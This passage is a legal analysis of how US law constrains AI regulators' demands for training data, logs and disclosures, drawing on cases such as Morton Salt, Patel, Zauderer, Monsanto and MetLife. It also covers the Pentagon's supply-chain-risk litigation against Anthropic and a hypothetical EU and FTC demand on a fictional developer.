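The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches but gives companies little protection against an ordinary subpoena for documents. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court let the FTC demand reports from salt producers. The agency has to stay within its authority, describe what it wants clearly enough and ask for information reasonably relevant to its inquiry. It can investigate without evidence of a breach, even "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

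A developer would argue that a demand for every log is too broad and too expensive to meet. The agency would answer that the company chose to keep the logs and that a business of its size can expect extensive requests. Courts usually side with the agency unless complying would seriously disrupt the business, though they often encourage the parties to narrow the demand.

Companies have more protection against on-the-spot inspections. Los Angeles used to require hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could be arrested. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the rule 5–4 because hoteliers had no chance to have a neutral person review the demand before they faced a penalty. The FTC's subpoenas meet this requirement because a company can object before a court enforces them. The SAFE AI Act's plan to put government evaluators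 inside AI companies would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge if the evaluators could open any file immediately.

The government could reply that AI is a "closely regulated" industry, like mining or firearms, where inspectors need no such review. The *Patel* court refused to add hotels to that list, partly because nothing about running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to public welfare. The government would have an easier case with a model that can write cyberweapons. But the existing exceptions mostly cover industries with a long history of detailed regulation, which AI doesn't have.

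Users also have rights in their conversations. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when a provider may give the government the contents of people's communications, and in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) a federal appeals court required the government to get a warrant for emails held by an internet provider. Courts have not settled whether chatbot conversations get the same protection. If they do, an agency could get Orrin's test records with a subpoena but would need a warrant for its customers' chats.

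### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak, including by publishing information. The test most favorable to the government comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisement. Under that test, the government may require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

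The Supreme Court showed the limits of that test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required some pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to tell clients about state services that included abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply because the notice concerned the state's services, not the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a case closer to AI, concerned a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The state defended the requirement as transparency about the companies' own policies. A federal appeals court found the reporting rules probably unconstitutional because they made companies express opinions on disputed political questions.

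A rule that made Orrin publish Tern's training compute or the dates of its web scraping would be fairly safe from a compelled-speech challenge, since those are facts about its own product. A rule that made it publish its view of how Tern might spread "misinformation" would much more closely resemble the law challenged in *X Corp.* Catastrophic-risk reports fall between the two because they mix test results with predictions. xAI has raised a compelled-speech claim against California's training-data law, so a court may soon rule on factual disclosures.

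These cases help a company less against a confidential subpoena. The government can reply that it is collecting existing records for an investigation, not telling the company what to say to the public. That reply is convincing for logs and data sets, but weaker if officials order the company to write a new assessment of a political controversy.

### Trade secrets as property

A trade secret loses its value once competitors know it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto had submitted secret data about its pesticides to the Environmental Protection Agency to get them registered. The Supreme Court held that such data could be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay for taking it.

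The result depended on when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets, and Monsanto could reasonably rely on that. After 1978, applicants had notice that the agency might disclose or use their data in certain ways, so a company that still applied had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell.

A developer would argue that its data mixture and filtering methods are secrets worth many millions, and that publishing them would destroy that value. The government could reply that anyone who releases a model after a disclosure law takes effect has accepted disclosure as a condition of release. That reply is weaker for models released earlier, and California's training-data law covers models released as far back as 2022. It is also disputed whether the right to sell an ordinary product is a benefit that a state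 can trade for secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients.

Monsanto's case offers little support for refusing to show a secret to a regulator who keeps it confidential, because that is different from publishing it. And the usual remedy for a taking is payment afterwards, which doesn't stop the disclosure. Orrin would do best to use this doctrine to insist on secure inspection and strict limits on who sees the data.

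### Statutory authority and good reasons

US agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have decided what an ambiguous statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reading. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside "arbitrary" decisions, for example when an agency ignores an important part of the problem or gives a reason that contradicts its own evidence.

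The insurer MetLife used this law to overturn a designation. In December 2014 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators created after the 2008 crisis, designated MetLife as a company whose distress could threaten the financial system. The designation would have put MetLife under Federal Reserve supervision. MetLife sued, and Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the designation in March 2016.

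The council had promised in its guidance to consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. For MetLife, it assumed the distress and looked only at the consequences, without admitting that it had changed its approach. It also refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. The government argued that the council's task was to prepare for a failure, not to predict one, and that the statute didn't require the council to consider the costs. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in 2018, so no higher court ruled on these arguments.

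An American agency with the power to designate AI models could easily make the same mistakes. Testers can show that a model helps with a cyberattack once someone has removed its safeguards, but not how likely anyone is to remove them. An agency could lawfully designate models on capability alone if its statute allowed this, but not after promising in published guidance to assess likelihood too. EU courts likewise expect the Commission to follow its own guidelines or explain why it hasn't.

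*MetLife* would be harder to use against US officials' current powers. The June 2026 executive order attaches no mandatory duties to the label "covered frontier model", so a court might find that the label has no legal consequences to review. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. A developer could still bring constitutional claims or argue that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers, but the second argument seldom succeeds. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company on a US trade blacklist, made that argument and lost in 2022. A developer could therefore lose in court even if it had the better reading of the rules on whether remote use is an export.

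### The supply-chain-risk label

In a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to use the company's model Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to label the company a supply-chain risk.

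The Pentagon applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Actions that include manipulating a product to "deny" its function |
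| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage anything in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, written one business day after Hegseth ordered the label. The government mainly feared that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it couldn't reach models already running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government stopped defending the claim. Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism.

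The appeals court majority ruled against Anthropic without needing to find sabotage. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports, the judges held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon would eventually need new versions. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that because "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", it should cover only deceptive acts and not a contractor's open restrictions.

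Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that Lin's decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another vendor, which Lin accepted the Pentagon could do, but a weaker reason to call the vendor a security risk. Henderson's reading of the 2018 law is more convincing, because on the majority's view almost any developer that trains a model to refuse requests could qualify as a security risk. Under the EU's AI Act, the same refusals can help a provider meet its duty to reduce risk.

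The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin relied on *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit's August 2026 ruling on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies". Unless the matter is truly urgent, the government must tell a company that it plans such a label, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit majority accepted a reply made after the label was applied. Anthropic had since made its arguments to the Pentagon and lost, so the majority considered any earlier error harmless.

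Lin has the better argument. The Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude worked, and Anthropic could have corrected the misunderstanding before Hegseth publicly committed himself. The same could happen to any developer when an official designates its model on the basis of a technical claim.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The court appears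 not to have decided by early December, so the label under the 2018 law remains in force.

The label determines who may supply the Pentagon and doesn't require Anthropic to hand over anything. But the litigation would influence a challenge to other designations, including Commerce's export order of June 2026. Rozenshtein reports that Hegseth publicly celebrated that order. Anthropic could have cited his reaction as evidence of retaliation, though Commerce would have replied that Hegseth didn't make the decision.

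### One demand under both systems

Suppose the Commission has designated Orrin's model Tern as a model with systemic risk. The Commission suspects that Orrin overstated how well it filtered dangerous material from the training data, and that users have since got working attack code from the model. It demands all the training data and six months of logs. Orrin also sells Tern in the United States, where the FTC suspects it of deceiving customers about safety and makes the same demand.

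| Part of the demand | Commission, under Article 91 | FTC subpoena |
|---|---|---|
| List of data sets and logs, with filter settings and error rates | Would probably stand | Would probably stand |
| Samples and search results from the training data | Would probably stand | Would probably stand, with confidentiality terms |
| Complete copy of the training data | Probably narrowed to inspection | Probably narrowed to inspection |
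| Logs of Orrin's own tests and of access to the weights | Would probably stand | Would probably stand if they bear on what Orrin told customers |
| Conversations from accounts linked to attack code | Would probably stand, with a data room for private material | Uncertain, as officials might need a warrant |
| Every user conversation for six months | Probably narrowed to searches and samples | Probably narrowed, and might need a warrant |

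The demand for a complete copy of the training data is hard to justify under either EU or US law, because searches and samples would show whether the filter worked. In the EU, Orrin would argue that the copy isn't "strictly necessary". In the United States, it would accept that the data is relevant but ask a judge for supervised inspection instead, since a leak would destroy its trade secrets. It could strengthen both arguments by offering that inspection before anyone sued.

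If Tern handles 2 million conversations a day, six months of logs would contain about 360 million. A random sample of 300,000, fewer than one in a thousand, would have a 95 percent chance of including a problem that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. To find rarer misuse, officials could have software search all the logs on Orrin's servers and then read only the matches. An American judge accepted a similar compromise in the New York Times case, where OpenAI had to produce a sample of 20 million conversations without identifying details.

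Even if a demand is upheld in full, the regulator may receive less than it asked for. If Orrin deletes API traffic after 30 days, a regulator that demands six months of it will get about one month.

The two demands differ most in whether Orrin must comply while it objects. Orrin can withhold disputed material from the FTC until a judge has considered the objection. In the EU, Orrin would have to sue and persuade a judge to suspend the request. Until then it would have to comply or risk a fine.
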